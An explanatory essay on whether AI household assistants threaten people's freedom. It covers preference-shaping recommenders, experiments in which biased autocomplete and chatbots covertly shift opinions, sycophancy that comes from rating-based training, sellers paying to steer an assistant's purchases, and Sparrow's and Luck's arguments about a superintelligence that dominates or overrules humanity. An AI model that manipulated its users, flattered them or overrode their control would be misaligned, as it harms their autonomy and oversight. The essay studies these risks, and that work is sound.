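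Yudkowsky had doubts about the idea from the start, and wrote in 2004 that he might abandon it the following year. Arbital's account still presents it as an ideal, but one far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which should carry out a limited task instead. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way of combining people's wishes, in which people bargain from the assumption that each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Under that method, if 1% of people truly wanted to make everyone else suffer, they could demand almost anything in return for not doing so. Yudkowsky added that the whole proposal "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even if they had a long time to think about it.

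## Could the computer shape the wishes it then satisfies?

An assistant can avoid overruling an inconvenient wish by getting the person to want something else. A company can't observe satisfaction directly, so it tunes its software to produce signs of satisfaction, such as clicks, high ratings and groceries that nobody sends back. The software can produce more of these signs by serving people's wants better, or by changing them into wants that are easier to serve. Preference shaping means changing what a person wants. Huxley's Controllers did it on purpose, but it can also be an unintended side effect of optimisation.

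### Ten rounds of clicks

Suppose a program shows a woman either a news story or an outrage video in each round, and scores a point whenever she clicks. She clicks on news half the time, however often she sees it. Her chance of clicking on a video starts at 30% and rises by 10 percentage points each time she is shown one, up to 90%. The table compares showing her only videos with showing her only news.

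| Round | Chance that she clicks on the video | Average video clicks so far | Average news clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 80% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 90% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

Showing news gets more clicks over one round, but over ten rounds showing videos gets 6.9 clicks, compared with 5 for news. The total for videos is higher after the fifth round. No mixture of the two gets more clicks over ten rounds than showing videos every time.

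The program can learn to change her tastes without being designed to, if its developers let it try different sequences of videos on many users and keep the ones that earn the most clicks. A program that maximizes only the chance of the next click is safer, since it would never choose a video with a 30% chance over one with a 50% chance. But recommendation programs often show people a few things at random to find out what they like. If the woman happens to be shown three of the 30% videos this way, her chance of clicking on the next one rises to 60%, and even a program that maximizes only the next click would do better to switch to them.

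A household assistant could do something similar if its makers scored it on how few deliveries people return. Someone who has the same curry every Tuesday is easier to predict than someone who cooks a different supper every night. If repeated suggestions make a person fond of the curry, the assistant's score rises. Lanier feared that people would simplify themselves to suit their software, and this scoring would reward the software for helping them do it.

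### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. Researchers usually train a machine to maximise a fixed reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world around her. Its total score over H steps is then:

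U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t from 0 to H − 1

Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the machine's action. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use for scoring.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. If he were a believer, he would always want to see them. No way of treating Bob is best by both standards, and they call such cases normatively ambiguous. If the AI scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time, exposing him scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one, so the total is zero after the second step and positive from the third.

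To tell whether a machine has influenced someone, we also need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a machine that does nothing as the comparison. By their definition, there is an incentive for influence if every best policy makes the person's θ develop differently than it would under the inactive machine. They prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that scores each step by the person's current opinion will always change her if it plans far enough ahead. In their proof, she has two possible states and can't return to the first, and her long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it. The same reasoning applies to the woman with the videos, although she changes in several steps instead of one. The program loses a few clicks early on and then earns 0.9 per round instead of 0.5.

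Choosing a different θ seems the obvious solution. Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices and found a serious fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each step | The machine gains by changing her, as it does with Bob |
| The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person as she was at the start | The machine holds her to wants she may have outgrown |
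| The person she would have become without the machine | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each step, but her wants must develop as they would have without the machine | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next step only | The machine is less capable, and quick tricks still pay |
| One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the machine may still lead her away from that version |
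| Every version she could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the machine | Often the only acceptable machine is one that does nothing |

A machine that serves a person's original preferences can still change them and leave the person miserable, even though it seems to gain nothing by the change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A machine serving this ambition would urge him to become a poet and keep him at it. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it, so the machine has changed his preferences by serving them. It goes on serving the old ones while he is miserable.

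Letting the person judge at the end has the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that maximised her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, if that were easier than continuing to encourage her, and she would end up eating badly but content. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues liken to judging at the end. They think this training may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

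Having the machine optimize only for short-term results rules out forms of influence that take many steps, but not those that work immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the site less tomorrow, and a program can account for that harm only if it optimizes over a longer period. This was one reason YouTube explored optimizing for longer-term results.

We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are bad, either. If the videos in the click example showed string quartets, every number could stay the same, but many people would call the result an education. Carroll and colleagues found that a different story about the same equations could make the influence seem desirable. They built their small examples to show that each choice can fail, so we can't estimate from them how often it would. They are cautiously optimistic that machines could find acceptable compromises,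 since people help friends who change their minds without having a theory of how to do it.

### Wants that shrink to fit

An assistant can also affect what someone wants by leaving things out. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable of the fox to describe adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People likewise stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

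Suppose the assistant never suggests fresh fish, because fish often arrives late and people send it back. After two years its owner no longer thinks of fish as something she eats. She sends back less food, has no complaints, and a model of her tastes would correctly predict that she won't ask for fish. Forster's Vashti similarly came to hear the Machine's sighs as part of the melody.

Her contentment is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is serving her well. Offering her good fish at a fair price for a month would be a better test. If she started eating it again, the narrow list had been suppressing her taste for it. If she still didn't want it, she might have lost the taste for other reasons, or the change might have become permanent. People adjust to limits all the time, and an adjusted want isn't worthless. Someone who has come to love the small garden she can afford really does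 love it, and a designer who dismissed every such want as false would be close to claiming to speak for her "real" self.

### Influence that people can't see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which typically works by exploiting weak points in how people decide. This excludes honest argument, and it also excludes coercion, because someone with a gun to her head knows what is being done to her. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process.

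An assistant could secretly influence its owner even if everything on her screen were true. It might learn that she accepts more suggestions after a bad night's sleep, and put the expensive curry at the top of the list on those mornings without her knowing why. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, called this a "hypernudge" in an article of that name (2017). A hypernudge uses data about each person to rearrange her options, then adjusts them again according to how she responds, whereas an ordinary nudge, such as fruit at eye level in a canteen, is the same for everyone.

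These definitions are hard to apply to a program that has no purpose. The click program doesn't lie to the woman, and nobody designed it to exploit her. If manipulation has to be intentional, the program doesn't manipulate her, although a company that studied the results and left it running might. The distinction matters for laws that ban manipulation, but it matters less to the woman, whose evenings have filled up with outrage videos either way.

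### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. In one group, a hidden instruction made it suggest arguments that social media was good for society, and in the other, arguments that it was bad.

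People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Laziness can't explain all of this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant also affected the writing of people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when these supported their own view, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

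*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments, with 2,582 people in all, by a team that included four of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words shifted. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments explained only part of the shift.

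In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with the assistant moved towards its positions, and the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

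The researchers deliberately biased these assistants and measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so the experiments don't show how strongly an ordinary product influences people or how long the effect lasts. They do show that an assistant can influence people who see every word it suggests and think it is fair.

People may also prefer a tool that misrepresents them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI saw the writers as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these changes but preferred the AI's text even when they knew about them. The researchers then trained reward models, programs that score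 text, to reduce the changes people objected to, and users accepted the resulting text less often. A company that tuned its assistant to produce text that users accept would therefore tend to keep the distortions its customers complain about.

### Recommendations change choices more than opinions

The evidence on recommendations is more reassuring. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants answered questions about politics, then returned a week later to watch a video and choose more from the recommendations beside it. The researchers varied how one-sided those recommendations were. This changed which videos participants chose and how long they stayed, but barely changed their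 political attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Liu and colleagues warn that longer exposure, or particularly susceptible viewers, might give a different result.

Longer experiments point the same way. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial that substantially cut how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and its title gives the conclusion. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers think worse of their political opponents immediately afterwards. But they also cite a study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found no significant effect of this kind between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues add that this kind of trial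 misses an indirect effect, in which an algorithm rewards angry posts, people write more of them, and that changes what everyone reads.

For a grocery assistant, what people chose in the YouTube experiments matters more than what they believed, because the click program only has to change what the woman clicks on, not her politics. Recommendations did change what people watched.

A field experiment on a working platform comes closer to the feedback loop in the click example. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examined a temporary campaign meant to do some social good. While it ran, people behaved differently, and the recommendation system treated this behaviour as information about their tastes and rearranged their feeds accordingly. They went on using the platform more after the campaign ended, though nobody had set out to make it more engaging. The researchers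 attribute the lasting change mainly to what the system had learned, and think persuasion or novelty alone can't account for it.

### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence for much longer than the autocomplete experiments did. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

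Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

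Other experiments confirm that AI is very good at open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 conversations. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the humans did. Tadepalli also argues that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside experiments, although any political campaign could buy it.

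Part of the advantage may come from how people treat a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. Warnings did not reduce the effect of the biased autocomplete, possibly because people who expect an argument can prepare to resist it, while people finishing a sentence don't think they are in an argument.

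Disclosure protected people less when they were choosing an investment. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

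### An assistant kept for years

The result from Velez and colleagues is reassuring about an assistant that slips political arguments into other conversations, but it is harder to apply to everyday choices such as what to have for supper. An economic policy may come up only occasionally in eight weeks of chat, whereas a household has to eat every day. People also hear about politics from friends, newspapers and rival parties, but they hear few competing arguments about what to have for supper. Tastes that people hold lightly and rarely discuss are probably easier to change than their political views, though these experiments didn't test that.

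Small effects could also add up, though there is no good reason to expect them to grow steadily, because people forget, meet other influences and run out of room to change. If covert persuasion did move opinion by another point every eight weeks, the shift would be about 6.5 points in a year and 32 in five years. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI left people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. Someone who talks to her assistant every morning would have the next conversation long before an effect that lasted for weeks had worn off.

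Velez and colleagues' reassurance depends on people seldom choosing to have a persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics, but people who own an assistant often ask it for advice, such as which fund to put their savings in, which school to visit or whether a sofa is worth the money. The index-fund experiment suggests that they might follow bad advice even when they know who is paying for it.

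The persuasion experiments also used machines whose direction the researchers had chosen in advance. The click program worked out which of the woman's habits would change, and a company could run the same kind of search on each customer for years. This could have stronger effects than a fixed script, or mostly harmless ones, such as making a household fond of curry. A trial that gave assistants to some households and not to others, and followed both for several years, could help show which is more likely. Researchers would need to start soon, because Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person would have changed with no machine, and people who have lived without an assistant will become harder to find as assistants spread.

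## Is a benevolent machine still a master?

Suppose a five-year trial found no harm from household assistants. The families that had one kept their own tastes and opinions, got the groceries they wanted and were a little happier than families without one. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still ask what prevents the assistant, or the company behind it, from treating them worse in the sixth year. If only goodwill does, then on his theory of freedom the families had a master for all five years of the trial.

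### The kind slave-owner and the slack reins

Pettit takes the idea from republican Rome, where being free meant having no *dominus*, or master. A slave with a kind owner might go years without a blow or a harsh order, but he was still a slave because he could live as he liked only while his owner let him. Pettit calls this relation domination. He sees it today where employers can fire people at will, and where law or culture gives husbands powers that their wives lack.

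Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's definition to advertising and social media. One agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It has the capacity to interfere. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. An assistant could drop decaf from the list, add a fee to it or claim that it had sold out.
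- It can do so at will, or "arbitrarily" in Pettit's older wording. This means unchecked, so even a wise and kindly decision is arbitrary if the person it affects has no control over it.
- It can do so in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make. The ones that matter most are those people need for a good life in their society, such as how to manage their affairs, whom to associate with and where to live. Somebody who could veto only a woman's jam would hardly be her master.

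Interference that a person controls is not domination. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Similarly, the gambler who told his assistant to keep him out of betting sites can't use them tonight, but he set the terms of that restriction himself.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares this theory with two rivals that he finds in Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. The table applies all three theories to a woman who wants coffee and whose assistant can act without her permission.

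| What the assistant does | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks coffee, which she wants | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Blocks tea, which she doesn't want | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Blocks nothing, but could at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

Berlin had a good argument against the Hobbesian view. If blocking an option makes people less free only when they want it, a prisoner can free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that freedom meant having all the doors open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them whenever he pleased.

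Pettit makes the same point with a horse. Shand (2014) explains in *Just Freedom*, a review of Pettit's book of that name, that a horse with slack reins still has a rider, who can tighten them at any moment. Pettit (2009) observes in *Program for a Progressive Politics* that people who oppose regulating markets often say it is best to give people free rein.

A defender of non-interference can answer that the horse has little to complain about if the rider is very unlikely to pull on the reins. Pettit accepts that people should worry more when interference is more likely. But he thinks they also have a complaint about the power itself, however unlikely it is to be used, and even if they don't know it exists. His view is easiest to accept when people do know about the power, because they then watch themselves. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window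 so that adverts for rings won't follow him onto other devices and spoil the surprise. He has changed what he does even though nobody has interfered with him.

Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for judging whether people have enough protection. Free people can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. How people feel doesn't settle whether they are free, since a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her, and a slave may feel defiant while his master still has power over him.

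Pettit argues that a state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if they share control over how it does so. They must be able to contest its decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets, and to replace those who make the laws. Someone who loses out under a law should then have reason to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of people hostile or indifferent to her.

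The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that on this theory domination is everywhere, since any group of strangers could band together and overpower you. Pettit replies that having a power is different from possibly gaining it later. A company that can change its customers' assistants tonight has power over those customers now, but a rival that might buy the company next year does not.

Kolodny thinks the real evil is being inferior to another person. He calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body, and ranking one below a machine might be the same mistake. Pettit tests Kolodny's view on Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were her problem, it would have been solved by an entirely kind husband, perhaps one who was even sorry about the power the law gave him. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change.

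### "If we're lucky"

Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot, quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky warned that if computers ever took control, people might never get it back and might live only as long as the machines allowed. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

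The wording may not be exact, since the same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may also have been trying to shock. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before a 1993 interview, a former associate told him to ignore any outrageous remark unless Minsky made it three times.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes the remark to describe the best case. Many people who fear superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans in nearly every field, hope to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that if they succeeded, we would still be slaves, because the machine could interfere in any of our choices and nobody could stop it. We would be like a pet that can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

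One objection is that a friendly machine would interfere only when doing so served our interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

The machine might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he wants power to be "hostage to reason", by which he means that rulers must both justify what they do and lose their power if they fail to convince people. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

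*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the usual republican remedies would not help. An independent central bank is tolerable partly because legislators can change its mandate, and sometimes do. People dominated by a bank or an official can reform the institution. But if the machine dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, no particular institution is at fault, and a formal right to overrule the machine is worth little to people who could not exercise it in practice.

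Sparrow admits that a machine that never wanted to harm anyone pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He answers that if such a machine did want to "eat" us, it could, so we would still depend on its wishes. We would be free only if it could not act against our interests, presumably because it was designed to be unable to want to. Sparrow is unsure whether a machine limited in this way would be an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose these limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

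Sparrow's answer relies on a fine distinction between a machine that will never want to harm people and one that could never want to. The two might behave identically for a thousand years. If people are free under one and slaves under the other, their freedom depends on a fact about the machine's design that they may have no way of checking.

### Would the same argument condemn God?

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said that he would be happy for people to be the family pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Wozniak before setting out Sparrow's argument in steps:

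1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If so, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
4. Therefore we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck finds the first premise initially plausible, since most people value freedom and Pettit thinks justice and democracy depend on it. The second follows from Pettit's definition of freedom. The third assumes that even a friendly machine could interfere arbitrarily. To test it, Luck replaces the machine with the philosopher Richard Swinburne's God, who is all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and therefore perfectly good. This God might never intervene in the world, but could. Each of Sparrow's points about the machine then has a parallel for God.

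| Sparrow on the machine | Luck on God |
|---|---|
| A benevolent dictator is still a dictator | God's goodness gives people no control over God |
| We could not overthrow it | We could not overthrow God |
| If it could not want to harm us, it might not be an agent | God cannot want to do wrong, but people still regard God as an agent |
| We could not look it in the eye as equals | We could not look God in the eye as equals |

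Anyone who wants God to exist, even an unbeliever, must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first by imagining two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence makes humanity rich, luxury slowly corrupts people, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates people in it.

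We should therefore want what Luck calls optimal freedom, the most freedom we can have while something could still overrule us for the right reasons. Luck compares this with childhood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would also destroy the care and intimacy children need.

The comparison with God challenges only people who would welcome God. Someone who dislikes the idea of a ruler in heaven whom nobody can question can accept that both God and the machine would be masters. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and courts can remove them from abusive parents.

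The story about the aliens does less damage to Pettit's theory than it seems to. Pettit wants to protect liberties that everyone can exercise at once, which rules out a freedom to exterminate one's neighbours. A law against murder dominates nobody if the people who live under it share control of it. The story gives us a reason to want something that can stop us, but not yet a reason to want it beyond anyone's control, since a force answerable to both humans and aliens might be enough. Luck could reply that the humans in the story are corrupt and the aliens don't know what is coming, so an uncontrolled guardian is the only option left. Most people would probably then prefer the guardian to the slaughter, but they would still be accepting a master because of an emergency.

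Sparrow and Luck agree on a good deal. Luck accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free. Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become its pets, though he regards this as a threat and not a promise. They differ over how much the lost freedom matters, which depends heavily on whether anyone could tell a good master from a bad one. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but a machine is good only if its builders succeeded. If the builders failed, people who cannot overrule the machine have no remedy. People discover and correct such failures by contesting decisions, so if they give that up in exchange for the machine's benefits, they also lose their means of making sure those benefits continue. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

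Even a reliably good master might leave people worse off in one respect. In a 2021 talk, the political theorist Josiah Ober drew on Aristotle to argue that people flourish partly by reasoning together about how to live, and by ruling and being ruled in turn. If a guardian settled every public question correctly, people would lose this part of life. Ober says Aristotle also worried that free people who spend their lives taking orders become "slaves by practice". The citizens of Banks's Culture live under kindly Minds but still vote on whether to go to war.

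### The owner's switch and the company's update

Today's household assistant is nothing like a superintelligence. Its owner can pause it, delete it or take away its access to her bank account, and she has no reason to flatter it. As long as she can manage without it, the machine itself is not her master.

The company that runs the assistant is a better candidate for master than the assistant itself, because the company can change the assistant overnight. Pettit holds that corporate bodies can dominate people, and he lists corporations and their customers among the relationships where this happens. He also holds that an agent must know about its power to dominate anyone. A company knows that it can update its product, but it is much less clear that a grocery assistant knows it has any power.

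Hamilton discusses two philosophers, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no will. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it would replace officials whose decisions vary with their mood or hunger. But they add that a bank's lending algorithm must not simply pass on the will of its creators, and that customers must be able to challenge its decisions. If they are right, a machine that replaced a human servant could not become our master, but the people behind it could.

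An off switch gives the owner only crude control over the company, because she can refuse the whole service but can't dispute a single change to it. If an update starts listing the company's own coffee first, she may not notice, and if she does, she can only put up with it or leave. Pettit's idea of contestation requires more than this. She would need to be able to find out about the change, object to it, and make the company take her objection into account even when it would rather ignore it.

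Being able to leave still gives her some protection. If she can move to a rival in an afternoon and take her records with her, the company has a reason besides kindness to treat her well. The protection weakens if every rival has made the same change, or if she has come to rely on an assistant adapted to her.

Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz disagree about whether good design could solve this problem for personal AI advisers, which help people think through their values. Queloz worries that powerful organisations would use such advisers to manipulate people, and that a user could hardly argue with an adviser that remembered 132 occasions on which she had felt differently. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives told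 her the same thing. He adds that outsiders would have almost no way to interfere with an adviser that took in information only from its user.

Lang's design would help, but he concedes that it would be hard to verify that an adviser was not secretly carrying someone else's values. Thirty friends also have different interests, while one company controls everything that an adviser remembers and mentions. If the company could quietly abandon the design, its users would again depend on its goodwill. Lang agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come first, and that the public should be able to contest the norms such advisers follow.

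### When sellers pay the supplier

A supplier has a stronger motive to use its power when sellers pay it. OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October OpenAI was offering them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts help to pay for the free version of ChatGPT, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

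Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out what the user intends over several turns of conversation, and that auctions help decide which adverts appear. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that chooses adverts runs separately from the one that writes the answers, so a fault in the advertising service doesn't delay a reply. This separation could also help to keep advertisers' money from influencing the answers, but OpenAI could change it.

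Payments from sellers would matter more if an assistant did the shopping than if it showed adverts beside its answers, because the assistant would then choose what to buy. Suppose a user values one coffee at £10 a week and another, at the same price, at £9.50, but the second roaster pays the assistant's supplier 80p a bag. If the assistant buys the second coffee, the supplier gains 80p a week and the user loses 50p, or £26 over a year. She would probably never notice, and few people would go to court over £26, but across a million households the loss would be £26 million a year. Pettit's list of protections against domination includes class actions, in which many consumers sue together, and these suit a harm that is small for each person but large in total.

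In this example, the power belongs to the supplier. The assistant follows the supplier's settings, which determine whether payments count and how much, and the supplier can change them whenever it likes. The roaster is not her master, because it only pays for influence and a higher bidder could replace it next week. "Master" would still be too strong a word for the supplier if it controlled only her coffee. The word fits better if the same assistant also handles her savings, her job applications and her letters. Telling her about the payments might not protect her much, since disclosure made no difference in the index-fund experiment.

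A supplier that earned all its income from subscriptions would have less reason to steer its users, but the same power to do so. For Pettit, changing what the supplier wants is not enough unless somebody can also hold it to account.

### From goodwill to legal duty

Laws can entitle customers to a company's good behaviour. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is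 higher.

The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap in the law. An assistant would probably break the law if it deceived a confused old man into giving away his savings, but probably not if it put an expensive curry at the top of the list after its owner slept badly, or led its owner to spend an extra 50p a week on coffee.

A second European law might cover some of these smaller harms. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which would strengthen consumer protection online. The consultation covered misleading designs, addictive features and personalisation that takes advantage of people's vulnerabilities. Depending on its wording, a rule about personalisation could apply to the curry even if no single order did much damage.

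A duty of loyalty would go further, because it would govern the whole relationship. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes one version, a fiduciary duty. A loyal assistant would have to buy the £10 coffee, whatever the other roaster paid. The duty would have to bind the supplier as well as the software, because the supplier could change the software.

Such a duty would matter even if it never changed what the assistant bought. A company that buys the better coffee out of kindness can stop at any time, and without the duty, its customer could only leave. With it, she could sue, but to win she would have to show why the assistant chose as it did, and the company would probably hold the records.

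## Do people who are served lose the ability to act for themselves?

A duty of loyalty could stop a supplier from exploiting people who rely on its assistant, but they would still rely on the assistant. Even a perfectly loyal servant can leave a household helpless by doing everything well. The best-known philosophical account of how masters come to need their servants is a short passage in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807).

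### The lord and the bondsman

Hegel's story goes roughly like this:

1. Two self-conscious beings meet. Each wants the other to recognise him as free, and they risk their lives fighting over it.
2. One of them fears death more than he wants recognition, so he gives in. He becomes the bondsman and the other becomes the lord.
3. The bondsman works on things, and the lord consumes what he makes.
4. The lord's satisfaction never lasts, because he uses things up. The bondsman has to hold back his own desires while he works, and what he makes outlasts the work. He sees his own skill and thought in it, and comes to understand himself as more than the lord's tool.
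5. The lord now depends on the bondsman for his dinner. He also depends on him for the recognition he fought for, which is worth little because it comes from someone he treats as a thing.

In Hegel's account, the bondsman doesn't overthrow the lord. Hegel turns next to Stoicism, which looks for freedom in thought, so he isn't predicting that servants will take over. He also says little about the lord losing practical skills such as cooking.

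The lord's side of the story carries over to machines fairly well, because it needs only one self-conscious person. When a woman asks her assistant for supper and it arrives, she enjoys the food without dealing with burnt onions or a shop that has run out of rice, but she also misses whatever she would have learned from dealing with them. The bondsman's side is harder to transfer. A grocery assistant may get better at shopping with practice, but there is little reason to think that it discovers itself through the work. It never fought anyone for recognition, and its owner isn't hoping that it will acknowledge her as free.

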